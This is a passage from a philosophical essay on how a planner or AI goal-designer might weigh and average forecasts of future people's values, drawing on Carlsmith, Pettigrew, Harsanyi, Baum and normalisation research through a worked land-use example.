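Armstrong stipulates that there is nothing left to find out. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) gives reasons to expect that this is true of extrapolated volition in general. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of idealisation, such as learning all the facts. The view is attractive because it allows people to be wrong about what they value, but it needs a way to tell a good process from brainwashing. If people had a utility function written in their heads, one could check that the process left it unchanged. Carlsmith assumes that they don't. On this view, what a person values is whatever comes out of the process, so it can't be used to check the process.

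He considers three ways to choose one. The first is to give the person full information. This would make her almost godlike, and she might end up wanting a world that her present self finds incomprehensible. What she ended up wanting could also depend on the order in which she learned things. And full information doesn't determine how to weigh simplicity against intuition, or one desire against another. Carlsmith imagines a novel without factual errors that regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may see this change as brainwashing before reading the novel and as insight afterwards.

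A second way is to use whatever process the person now endorses. But her views about how to reflect may conflict as much as her other values do, and her choice might depend on the weather or on which books she has read. This approach also treats her as infallible about the process, which determines everything else. The third way is to use the process she would endorse after idealisation, which is circular. Someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips could sincerely endorse the brainwashing, so endorsing a process afterwards is little evidence that it was a good one.

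Carlsmith has not shown that the endpoints of idealisation differ. He allows that many idealisation processes may converge, and only guesses that people's conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where they started. Even if the endpoints differ, hardly any of a person's plausible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, so she can still rule those aims out.

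Yudkowsky once similarly suggested in passing that one could extrapolate a single person into a spread of outcomes and look for coherence there. This works for part of Armstrong's case. When the number of people is fixed, total and average utilitarians rank every outcome alike, because the average is the total divided by a constant. If the compromise theory agrees with them there, the planner needs no weights for decisions that leave the population size unchanged, whether the spread is ignorance or indeterminacy.

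Moral realists hold that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, so if the endpoints disagree, some of them are mistaken. If a hundred students gave three different answers to the same sum, nobody would conclude that the sum had no answer. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, considers whether we can treat uncertainty about morality much as we treat uncertainty about ordinary facts. On this view, the share of runs that end in a theory is only evidence about whether it is true. Total utilitarianism isn't 45% likely to be true just because 45 runs ended in it, since a bad but persuasive argument could have misled all 45, and all three theories could be false.

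The realist still has to explain how anyone could recognise the correct endpoint. Carlsmith thinks realists have almost no answer to why our moral beliefs should match independent moral facts. A commenter replied that the lack of an answer is weak evidence against realism, because people may not be clever enough to have found one yet. The students' sum is an easier case because arithmetic, unlike population ethics, has an agreed method of checking answers.

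The dispute about realism doesn't fully settle whether a spread is ignorance. If all hundred simulations would reach the same opinion after running for longer, someone who thinks that value depends on a person's idealised attitudes could say that there is an answer she hasn't discovered yet. And someone who believes in moral facts needn't think that every question has an answer. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) discusses cases where it is indeterminate what a person morally ought to do, and evaluates three kinds of theory about how she should then decide.

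### What waiting is worth

If the spread reflects ignorance, a planner who has good reason to trust the shares can treat them as probabilities and compare the expected score of acting now with that of waiting. In version A of the land example, the mixed landscape has the best expected score today, 0.45 × 6 + 0.40 × 6 + 0.15 × 10 = 6.6. If the government first learned which cluster would come about, it could choose that cluster's favourite option and score 10 every time, a gain of 3.4 points. It should wait for this information if waiting loses fewer than 3.4 points and leaves all three options available. In version B, the best expected score today is only 4.5, from leaving the land wild, so the same information would add 5.5 points.

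Partial information can raise the expected score substantially or not at all. In version A, research that revealed only whether cluster 1 would come about would raise the expected score by 2.2, to 8.8, because the government would leave the land wild if cluster 1 was coming and settle it otherwise. Research that revealed only whether cluster 3 would come about would add nothing, because the government would choose the mixed landscape either way.

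Now suppose that the clusters are three equally legitimate endpoints of an extrapolation, and that the government already knows this. No discovery can raise its score from 6.6 to 10, so it gains nothing by waiting for one. Someone must also now defend the choice of 45%, 40% and 15% as weights. With those weights, leaving the land wild scores highest in version B. With equal weights it scores lowest, at 3.3, while the other two options tie at 4.

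Delay could still give people time to make up their minds. Carlsmith thinks a person has to create part of her values by choosing, rather than keep looking for them in what some hypothetical self would want. But someone who expects to discover those values during the delay may wait indefinitely.

In his 2014 paper, Williams proposes that a rational agent facing indeterminacy should resolve it by an arbitrary choice, which then constrains her later choices. Without that constraint, she might choose total utilitarianism and spend heavily on preparing land for a huge population, then switch to average utilitarianism and choose a small one. The money would be wasted by the standards of either theory. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss objects to Williams's theory, proposes alternatives, and denies that rationality has any essentially diachronic norms, which are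 rules that bind a person's choices at different times together. A person who accepts this denial can still take the prepared land into account, because it is part of her present situation.

Williams's arbitrary choice differs from averaging. If the planner in Armstrong's case picks one theory, she will choose the huge, medium or small population, whereas averaging with the 45-15-40 weights leads her to the large one, which isn't the best policy on any of the three theories. Under ignorance, the large population can be a sensible hedge because it has the smallest expected loss while she doesn't know which theory is correct. Under indeterminacy, no theory is correct, and every legitimate way of completing the person's values makes some other policy better. Averaging then needs a different justification, such as fairness between the possible selves.

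Armstrong's own justification is mainly caution. An AI that maximises a precise goal may cause a disaster if the goal leaves out something people care about, so he would rather give it a mixture that retains several candidates. A critic asked whether the AI would ever resolve the fuzziness, since otherwise it might waste astronomical resources on values that people might have had but don't. Armstrong answered that the fuzziness never goes away completely, and that he would accept a known loss to avoid a probable failure, especially if extra resources add less and less to what people value. The critic assumes that people have real values that the mixture misses. That assumption is false if their values are purely indeterminate, but a designer can rarely be sure that they are.

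### Telling the two apart

When forecasts of what people will actually value differ, the spread usually reflects ignorance. Only one of the predicted futures can come about, and the government in the land example could find out which by waiting a century. Some philosophers regard the future as indeterminate until it happens, but a planner can still treat it as something she will learn, because it will become determinate in time. Waiting alone won't settle what an extrapolated volition would be, because the conditions it assumes may never arise.

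The essay *Value uncertainty* distinguishes uncertainty about values from conflict between them. In its example, Dana cares both about maximising welfare and about absolutely respecting people's rights. She may try to work out which one she really values, though she values both. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that choosing between conflicting values means choosing under indeterminacy. If so, it is futile for Dana to search for her real value, just as it is futile to measure the colour patch again.

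In many cases the spread will reflect both ignorance and indeterminacy. Suppose that 10 of the 45 endorsements of total utilitarianism rested on a factual mistake, and that correcting it moves those 10 runs to average utilitarianism. The shares become 35, 25 and 40, so a planner who rounds now chooses the compromise theory. The correction removed some ignorance but did not narrow the distribution.

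A forecaster could therefore first correct errors and run the extrapolation again. If the outcomes converge, at least part of the spread was ignorance. She could also let versions of the person who reached different conclusions read one another's reasons. If one side kept finding mistakes in its own reasoning and the other didn't, that would be some evidence that the first was wrong. A change of mind alone would be weaker evidence, because manipulation could cause it. Carlsmith considers discounting any persuasion that would have worked regardless of its content, but points out that people become attached to their home towns in much the same way, and that some harmful ideas might persuade because of their content.

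Disagreement that survived all this would suggest indeterminacy but not prove it, since a realist could still say that some versions shared an unnoticed mistake. Gloor (2022), in *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension*, suggests replacing the broad term "moral uncertainty" with three narrower ones: uncertainty about one's idealised values, having under-defined values, and uncertainty about whether moral realism is true. A forecaster who can't tell ignorance from indeterminacy may be uncertain about whether moral realism is true.

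She then has some reason to keep looking. *Value uncertainty* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's argument that even people who reject moral facts should not be certain there are none, and that finding out is valuable because so much depends on the answer. But the chance that there is nothing to find makes looking less valuable. If the clusters in version A were endpoints of an extrapolation, with a 30% chance that one of them was correct and a 50% chance that waiting would reveal which one, the expected gain from waiting would fall from 3.4 points to about 0.5.

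## Which future values should count, and how much

Suppose the government in the land example believes its forecast that there is a 45% chance people a century from now will want the land left wild. It is not thereby obliged to give their wish 45% of the weight, or any weight. If officials were 90% confident that their great-grandchildren would approve of slavery, few would see this as a reason to bring slavery back. Every average or vote needs weights, and probabilities can serve as weights only if someone can explain why we should defer to values because people are likely to hold them.

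### For and against deferring

If later generations change their minds because they know more or have heard better arguments, their new values are evidence about what is worth wanting, much as an expert's opinion is. This reasoning gives no weight to changes that come from forgetting, fear or fashion.

Another explanation is that future people will have to live with the result. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, finds a similar intuition behind proposals to let an AI follow the combined views of society, namely that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This reason applies even if our descendants are no wiser than we are. But a government can protect people's interests without adopting their values. It can leave future people clean rivers whatever they believe, and if they were going to approve of persecuting a minority, concern for future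 people's welfare would be a reason to resist that view.

The main argument against deferring to future values is that values can change without improving. In the parallel-worlds experiments of Macy and colleagues, the first few people to answer largely determined which party backed a proposal. New values have no more authority than the ones they replace if they spread by such luck, and less if they spread by manipulation.

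Later approval is also not a reliable sign of improvement. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She can predict that if she doesn't wait, she will love her child and will not wish she had had a different one. Her approval would be sincere, but it is hardly a reason to conceive now. Governments face the same difficulty when they nudge people towards a choice and ask afterwards whether they approve. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's objection that people may approve only because the nudge led to an experience that changed their values.

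### One person with changing values

Pettigrew came to the subject through his own decision about whether to adopt a child. He had been unsure for over a decade, and he knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued. His book is about which values someone in this position should use to decide.

He rejects three simple answers. One is to choose whatever will give your future self what it most values, which he thinks gives too little weight to what you value now. Another is to follow your preferences about which values to have, but he sees no reason why these should overrule all the others. The last is to look for the one objectively correct set of values, which he finds implausible. He proposes to treat a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self decides on the group's behalf, by choosing the action *a* with the highest value of

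V(a) = Σₛ P(s, if a) × Σᵢ α(s,i) × U(s,i)

Here *s* is a possible course of her life, P is how likely she now thinks *s* is if she does *a*, and U(s,i) is the score her self at time *i* in *s* gives to *s*. The weights α lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 within each life. Only the values need averaging, because her present beliefs, if rational, already reflect what her earlier selves learned, but her present values don't include her other selves' values in this way.

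The formula separates the probability that a self with certain values will exist (P) from how much its values matter if it does (α).

Pettigrew illustrates this with Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She now scores the police job 3 and the conservation job 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will score that job 10. If she works in conservation, her scores won't change. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self weight α and her future self weight 1 − α, the police job is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 71%.

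That threshold depends heavily on the score of 10. When Pettigrew first describes the case, he supposes that police work will suit Aneri's later values only "very slightly better" than conservation suits her present ones. A score of 6 would fit this description better. With that score, she should join the police only if her present self has less than a third of the weight.

### Why a weighted average

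Pettigrew's argument for averaging starts from the idea that a compromise should lie no further than necessary from the views it combines. Suppose Omar scores a trip to the cinema 3 and a game of darts 6, Pepijn scores them 8 and 9, and Quentin scores them 6 and 3. Someone proposes 6 and 1 as the group's scores. If we plot each pair of scores as a point on a map, the proposal is 5.8 units from Omar, 8.2 from Pepijn and 2 from Quentin. Scores of 6 and 4 are closer to all three, at 3.6, 5.4 and 1. Pettigrew cites a theorem showing that scores closer to every member can be found whenever the proposal isn't a weighted average of the members' scores, but never when it is.

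The theorem depends on how one measures distance, and Pettigrew derives the map-like measure from five conditions. Suppose that one simply added up the differences instead. If one person scored two options 0 and 0 and another scored them 10 and 10, group scores of 10 and 0 would pass the test, because no alternative is closer to both people. The group would then strongly prefer one option although neither member cares which they get, so Pettigrew's measure seems the better one. But the theorem places no limits on the weights. A rule that gives the present self all the weight also produces a weighted average, so it passes too. (The scores must also be on a common scale, which the next section discusses.)

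Pettigrew takes one serious objection from Hild. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Both give staying at home a score of 0. Maura would score the film 3 if it is about the president and −5 if it is a political drama set in the city, and Noni's scores are the reverse. Each is 75% confident that it is the kind of film she likes, so each gives going an expected score of 1, and averaging these expectations favours going. But whichever kind of film it is, one of them will score it 3 and the other −5, an average of −1, so averaging their scores for each kind of film favours staying at home.

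Pettigrew tries to show the same reversal within one life, using a decision to adopt a girl, but his probabilities are inconsistent. They include a one-in-six chance that the girl is an introvert even when the evidence has made her parent certain she is an extrovert. With consistent probabilities, adopting scores 2 however finely he divides the cases. A reversal within one life needs something more, such as weights that depend on how things turn out.

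His general answer is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves cares about, and to average at that level of detail. A government would find this hard, because it would have to know everything every predicted society might care about. It would also have to decide what to forecast, because a future society's low score for settling the land might rest on a mistaken belief about floods, and a government that averaged such scores would adopt the mistake along with the values.

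### Past and future selves

Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on the weights. He suggests considerations people might use to set them, and the few firm requirements he finds are closer to moral requirements than rational ones.

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. When Derek Parfit was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire, and asks whether it still gives him a reason to write poems. Pettigrew thinks past desires can matter when past selves made sacrifices. His example is Blandine, who gave up time with her friends to practise and study because she wanted to be a musician. She now wants to study physics, and owes her university place partly to that work. Pettigrew argues that she should give her earlier selves some weight,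 which increases with how much they gave up, but only if the benefit was just and they weren't investing in the hope of repayment.

Pettigrew relies on Parfit's view of personal identity to decide how much future selves should count. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) held that identity consists in physical and psychological continuity, which come in degrees. Someone only weakly connected to the person who made a promise or committed a crime may therefore be less bound by the promise or less deserving of punishment. Pettigrew concludes that a person may reasonably give less weight to a future self with whom she will share few memories, beliefs and values, so more distant selves usually get less weight.

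Arif Ahmed objects that weights of this kind can make a person reverse her preferences as time passes, so that she loses money for nothing. Suppose a friend offers her a free ticket to one musical, and in the morning she pays a little to swap it for a ticket to another. In the afternoon she pays again to switch back. Pettigrew accepts that this can happen but denies that it makes her irrational. A fixed preference would have saved her money, but it would have served her morning self worse if the morning's choice had been final. The only principled way he sees to fix the weights for life is to make them all equal, and she would then have to decide largely on behalf of selves she barely recognises. This is a fair defence of her rationality, but she still loses money, and a government wastes much more when it clears a forest that its successors replant.

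Giving future selves more weight doesn't always help, because they may disapprove of whatever is chosen. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh knows that writing her novel would raise her standards so much that she would regret writing it, but that she would also regret not writing it. Pettigrew compares this to Krister Bykvist's example of someone contemplating marriage.

### Weights for whole societies

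Unlike a person's future selves, a society's future members are other people. Another of Pettigrew's examples therefore fits societies better than Parfit's idea of connectedness does. In this example, a kidnapper holds a group of people, and only one at a time can make decisions for everyone. Pettigrew thinks each person must take account of the others' preferences when deciding. Living generations are in a similar position towards later ones, who cannot yet decide anything.

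This gives future people some weight but doesn't determine how much. The table below applies five weighting rules to version B of the land example, in which people in clusters 1 and 2 find the mixed landscape nearly as bad as losing. The table also relies on the following invented assumptions. Societies in cluster 2 have four times as many people as those in the other clusters. People today score the wild land 2, the mixed land 9 and the settled land 3. A discount of 2% a year gives people a century ahead about 14% of the weight of people today. When people today hear how each culture would arise, 60% approve of cluster 1, 20% of cluster 2 and 80% of cluster 3.

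| Rule | Weights in % (clusters 1, 2, 3) | Wild | Mixed | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 45, 40, 15 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Probability × number of people | 20, 73, 7 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| Nearness in time | people today 88, all clusters together 12 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Probability × approval today | 57, 17, 26 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Equal for each cluster | 33, 33, 33 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

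Weighting future values by their probability suits a government that wants to satisfy whoever ends up living in its country. However, it also favours values that spread easily, for whatever reason.

Counting people makes sense if everyone has an equal claim. In this case the settlers win largely because there will be more of them, although the size of the population may depend on what the government does with the land. Over a longer period, future people could vastly outnumber the living, who would then have almost no say.

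The difficulty of forecasting does little to justify discounting later values, because a good forecast already includes that uncertainty in its probabilities. Pettigrew similarly argues that someone who prefers one block of chocolate today to two in a week can't explain this by the risk of dying first, unless she puts that risk at 50%. A better argument for discounting is that people have closer ties to the next few generations. Those ties explain why people care more about these generations, but they don't show that later generations have weaker claims.

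Approval by people today offers some protection against drift and manipulation. But they judge by their own values, so they may reject the changes they would have learned from.

Giving each cluster equal weight makes the result depend on where the forecaster draws the boundaries. If she split cluster 2 into farmers and town-builders who scored the options alike, settlement would win outright.

Any rule meant to do right by the people who will actually exist should account for how probable each set of future values is. Any further weighting is a judgment about how much those people's claims should count, and two governments with the same forecast could reasonably disagree about it.

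### Warnings and instructions

Yudkowsky would weight future values according to what they are used for. The rule behind his cheesecake example is that distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". He would also require more agreement the narrower the range of futures an AI would steer humanity into, and less agreement the narrower the range it would rule out.

He gives no numbers, but invented ones show how the rule might work. Suppose the government counts 20% of any predicted gain over the present state of the land and 80% of any predicted loss. In version A, if the land is now wild and changes to the mixed landscape, cluster 1 would lose 4 points, cluster 2 would gain 6 and cluster 3 would gain 10. Weighting these changes by probability alone gives an expected gain of 2.1 points. The adjustment turns this into a loss of about 0.7, so the land stays wild.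 If the land were already mixed or settled, it would also stay as it was under the same forecast and adjustment.

Applied this way, the rule protects whatever already exists. That is sensible when a change would be irreversible, as settling a wilderness may be. It is harder to defend when the existing state of affairs is the problem. The outcome also shouldn't depend on how a forecast is worded, but it can. A legislator in 1750 who foresaw that later generations would condemn slavery could have treated their judgment as an instruction to free the slaves and discounted it heavily, or as a warning to stop enslaving people and taken it seriously.

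### The generation that sets the rule

Dearnaley worries about giving a permanent advantage to whichever generation writes the goal of a superintelligent AI, especially if nobody can correct that goal later. He also worries about leaving values free to change, since genetic engineering and implants could eventually change them into almost anything. One remedy he considers is for the AI to follow the values of the time, with a penalty that grows as those values move away from the ones people held just before such AI existed. One could measure the distance by answering the same ethical questions under both value systems and comparing the answers.

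He finds this presumptuous, because the values of the late 2020s include racism, sexism and beliefs that date from before modern science, and later generations may well find us unenlightened. He would instead anchor to the average values of everyone who has ever lived. He estimates that about 7% of them are alive now, so the present generation would get that share of the weight. But this would give more influence to people who lived before modern science, and nobody knows much about what some of them valued, such as the inhabitants of North America near the end of the ice age. It would also give the dead equal weight merely for having lived, while Pettigrew's argument would support giving weight to those who made sacrifices for us.

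Dearnaley himself tentatively proposes a looser anchor. The AI would follow people's values at the time and break ties using their evolved instincts, such as the liking for happy children and gardens. Values that came from genetic engineering would count only if the altered people could still survive at least as well with Stone Age technology. He admits that any anchor strong enough to last would override descendants who disagreed with it, which he calls a posthumous veto.

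### Who belongs to the group

Each of these proposals starts from a list of whose values count. Baum separates three decisions that the designer of such a system must make: standing (whose values to include), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Whether future generations count is a question of standing. Forecasting their values is a form of measurement, so even a perfect forecast would not settle whose values to include or how to combine them.

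The choice of whose values to count can change the result even in small matters. Baum gives the example of a driverless car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. Going faster saves the passengers time, but it also pollutes the air for people outside the car, who have no say. He cites a study in which the energy a driverless car used per mile varied by 13% depending on its programming, which would be an enormous amount across all the world's cars. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and elections routinely exclude them. Their parents can vote with them in mind, but people who will be born centuries from now have nobody that close to vote on their behalf. There are also arguments for including animals, ecosystems and AIs.

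Baum argues that designers can't avoid these decisions by leaving them to the AI, because any procedure for deciding who counts must start by consulting some group. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. A procedure for setting the weights, or for deciding whether to count people's final verdicts or the values behind them, must also start with some group. The government in the land example could hold a referendum on how much future people should count, but only people alive today could vote in it.

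## Averaging the predicted values

Once a government has chosen its weights, it can average in two ways. It can average the scores that people in the predicted futures give each option and choose the option with the highest average. Or it can average the value systems, by looking for one that lies between them, and act on that. The examples here use the forecast shares as weights, but the arithmetic is the same for any other weights.

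### Adding the scores

The average score of an option x is

U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ × uᵢ(x)

where pᵢ is the probability of predicted future i, and uᵢ(x) is the score that people in that future give to x. The table applies this formula to the land example, with one variation on each version.

| Case | Wild | Mixed | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 4.5 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Version A, cluster 1's scores tripled | 13.5 | 12.0 | 4.3 |
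| Version B | 4.5 | 2.35 | 4.3 |
| Version B, shares of 43%, 42% and 15% | 4.3 | 2.35 | 4.5 |

The mixed landscape comes first in version A, where people in clusters 1 and 2 find it tolerable, and last in version B, where they don't. The difference is due entirely to strength of preference.

Tripling cluster 1's scores does not change what its people want or which gambles they would accept, but the land now stays wild. Any factor above about 2.2 has this effect.

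In version B, moving two percentage points of probability from cluster 1 to cluster 2 is enough to make settlement win, and no known method can forecast values a century ahead that precisely. Version A's result holds under much larger forecasting errors. If cluster 3 stays at 15%, the mixed landscape wins unless cluster 1's share exceeds 66% or cluster 2's exceeds 63%.

The sensitivity in version B does less harm on average than it appears to. If the true shares are 43%, 42% and 15% and the government leaves the land wild, it loses only 0.2 points of expected score. The people of cluster 2 lose far more, because they would score a settled landscape 10 and a wild one 0.

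### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding scores comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi's theorem was meant for the members of one society, but it applies equally well to the value systems of predicted futures. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three premises roughly as follows.

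1. Each individual's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. Among other things, it contains no circles, and mixing the same third prospect into two gambles never changes which of them is better.
2. The overall ranking obeys the same axioms.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this a Pareto condition.)

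It follows that a weighted sum of the individuals' scores, with positive weights, can represent the overall ranking.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs very little mathematics. Ann likes apples best, Bob likes strawberries best, and both like coconuts least. A coin toss decides which fruit they get, and it can be set up in two ways. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has an even chance of their favourite fruit in both tosses, so by the third premise the two tosses are equally good.

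Let the outcome with two coconuts have a value of zero. By the second premise, the value of a toss is the average value of its outcomes, so half the value of pleasing both people equals half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. Doubling both sides shows that the value of pleasing both is the sum of the values of pleasing each one alone. The addition comes from how expected utility theory handles probabilities, and the third premise extends it from chances to people.

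A forecaster would find the third premise hard to reject, since it would be strange to override a preference shared by every predicted future. The second is more open to doubt, and Greaves notes that critics have questioned whether an overall ranking has to obey the axioms. In version B, tossing a coin between wild and settled land has an average score of 4.4, slightly worse than leaving the land wild. A government that preferred the toss because it gives both large clusters a chance would be rejecting the second premise.

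The theorem also doesn't fix the size of the weights. Pivato explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* that some weights may be negative under a weaker Pareto condition, which only requires the overall ranking to be indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent. A person's liking for an option would then count against it. The full Pareto condition makes every weight positive but does not restrict them further.

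Even someone who knew the whole overall ranking might be unable to work out the weights. Pivato's condition for being able to do so is that each individual cares about some pair of gambles to which everyone else is indifferent. The land example, with three clusters and only three options, doesn't meet this condition. In version A, the original weights of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 put the mixed landscape 2.1 points above the wild one and 2.3 points above the settled one. Weights of 0.89, 0.86 and 0.05 give the same differences, so both sets rank every gamble the same way, even though cluster 3's share of the total weight is 15% in the original set and about 3% in the other.

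The theorem also doesn't supply a common scale. A weight of 0.45 on tripled scores is the same as a weight of 1.35 on the original ones, so both version A rows in the table are consistent with Harsanyi's premises. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's critics are right on this point, and that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey claimed that one could derive comparisons between people from the theorem and an overall ranking already judged to be fair, but the government is still looking for such a ranking.

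Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recount that Amartya Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics. One of his objections was that scores derived from gambles need not measure how well off people are, because they also reflect how people feel about risk. Suppose that people in clusters 1 and 2 would get 3.6 units of well-being out of 10 from the mixed landscape, and that everyone's score is √(10 × well-being). Their score is then 6, as in version A. If the government averages well-being instead of scores, the mixed landscape beats the wild one by only 4.56 to 4.5. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so gambles were a legitimate way to give it one. Her defence concerns the scale within one person's life, and it doesn't help to compare two people or two futures.

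### Choosing a common scale

A forecaster who lacks a common scale can use a normalisation, and the two main candidates have simple formulas:

range normalisation: (uᵢ(x) − lowestᵢ) / (highestᵢ − lowestᵢ)

variance normalisation: (uᵢ(x) − meanᵢ) / sdᵢ

The first method makes every value system's scores run from 0 to 1. The second gives them all the same standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean. Only the division can affect the choice. In the land example, each cluster's scores already run from 0 to 10, and their standard deviations are similar, between 4.1 and 4.5. Both methods therefore select the mixed landscape in version A and the wild one in version B.

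Normalisation methods give different results when value systems have different shapes. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, is mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. They judge normalisations by a principle of equal say, which holds that equally probable theories should have equal influence on decisions.

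Range normalisation does badly by this standard. In their example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie must not lie, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

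The absolutist theory sorts options into permitted and forbidden, so ordinary choices often involve its whole range, while the extremes of the utilitarian theory almost never come up. This gives the absolutist theory outsized influence over ordinary choices. A predicted society that regarded felling any tree as sacrilege, and little else as important, would gain influence in the same way.

Variance normalisation reduces this advantage by dividing each value system's scores by their standard deviation. If one value system scores half of a hundred options at 0 and the other half at 10, the standard deviation is 5. If another scores 98 options at 5, one at 0 and one at 10, it is about 0.7. After normalisation, a one-point difference in the original scores counts about seven times as much in the second value system as in the first.

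Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors also give two formal arguments, the first of which is geometric. They plot a value system's scores for two options as a point on a plane. Value systems that are indifferent between the options lie on a diagonal line and can't affect the choice, so one can measure a value system's influence by its distance from that line. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal influence means equal standard deviations, and the same holds for more options in more dimensions. But if the distance is the largest difference on any one option, equal influence means equal ranges. They admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure.

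Their other argument uses the idea of voting power, measured by how much a decision would improve, by a value system's own standards, if that system were given a tiny amount of extra probability. The decision that will arise and the division of probability among the other value systems are unknown. Under some assumptions about these unknowns, the improvement is the same for every value system only with variance normalisation. If voting power is instead measured by how often the extra probability changes the decision, the argument supports a different method, which equalises the average difference between pairs of options. Since only variance normalisation has support from both arguments, the authors tentatively prefer it.

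They also discuss the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If a decision is unimportant according to a theory, the theory should presumably have little influence on it. Predicted societies are made up of people, so fairness is a better reason for giving equal say to them than to theories. But equal say can still hide how much they care. Suppose the government has good evidence that people in cluster 2 barely care about the land, and that their scores in version B should be 0, 0.1 and 1 instead of 0, 1 and 10. Either normalisation would undo this change by scaling the scores back up. Normalising makes more sense when there is no such evidence.

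### How the list of options changes the scale

Both methods depend on which options the forecaster includes. Suppose somebody adds a fourth option, flooding the land for a reservoir. People in cluster 1 score it −20 and everybody else scores it 0. Cluster 1's scores now cover 30 points, so range normalisation shrinks every difference between them to a third of its size. In version B, on a scale from 0 to 10, the averages become 4.5 for wild, 5.05 for mixed, 7.3 for settled and 0 for flooded. Adding an option that nobody would choose has made settlement win, and variance normalisation gives the same winner.

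Duplicate options also cause a problem for variance normalisation. Suppose the government lists the wild landscape twice, once with a footpath in the north and once with one in the south, and nobody in any future cares about the difference. In version B this makes settlement win, because the duplicate raises the standard deviation of cluster 1's scores and lowers that of cluster 2's. Range normalisation is unaffected, since duplicates can't change the highest or lowest score.

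In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong, who worked on the question with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, regards such problems as a serious worry. Variance normalisation can change when an agent learns a fact that every value system treats as irrelevant, such as whether a distant star is slightly redder than expected. He concludes that range normalisation has the best formal properties, but he finds it conceptually suspect because the worst possible outcome affects the scale, which may invite extortion. He is most drawn to a method that makes the gap between the average policy and the best policy equal for all value systems. His former collaborators reject that method because it treats a value system differently from its exact opposite.

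One remedy for duplicates is to weight the options before computing the variance, so that the two footpaths share the weight of a single option. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors would weight each option by the decision-maker's original probability of encountering it, though someone still has to supply those probabilities.

The result also depends on whether the forecaster normalises afresh for each decision. If version B offered only the wild and mixed landscapes, range normalisation would stretch cluster 2's one-point preference for the mixed one to the full 10 points, and the mixed landscape would win by 5.5 to 4.5. When settlement is also an option, the wild landscape wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any method of this kind can produce a cycle, recommending B over A, C over B and A over C in three separate decisions.

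They would instead normalise once, over all the decisions that might arise. This also allows a decision to matter more to one value system than to another. They concede that this is much harder, because it requires knowing roughly where an option falls among all possible options. A government would need to know what a society a century from now would think of a vast number of choices that have nothing to do with land.

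A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested using money as the common unit, by giving a dollar the same value in every theory. A government comparing predicted futures might estimate how much of its own income each society would give up for its favourite landscape. But a society that despised wealth would give up almost any amount of it, and so gain enormous influence over the land. The commenter saw that the method could fail for a theory that doesn't care about dollars, and proposed using a broad basket of resources instead.

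### When rough comparisons are enough

A forecaster may know something about how strongly people will feel without having an exact scale. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) develops a model halfway between precise comparisons and none at all. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (Pivato, 2015) applies the idea to gains and losses. It may be clear that one change benefits a person more than another change benefits someone else, while other pairs of changes cannot be compared. *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) allows people's psychology to change, as it surely would over a century.

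How much precision the government needs depends on the decision. Suppose it trusts the scores of clusters 2 and 3, but cluster 1's scores may need to be multiplied by some factor k. In version A, the averages are then 4.5k for wild, 2.7k + 3.9 for mixed and 4.3 for settled. The mixed landscape has the highest average for any k between about 0.15 and 2.17, so the government would still choose correctly if cluster 1's scores were too high or too low by a factor of two.

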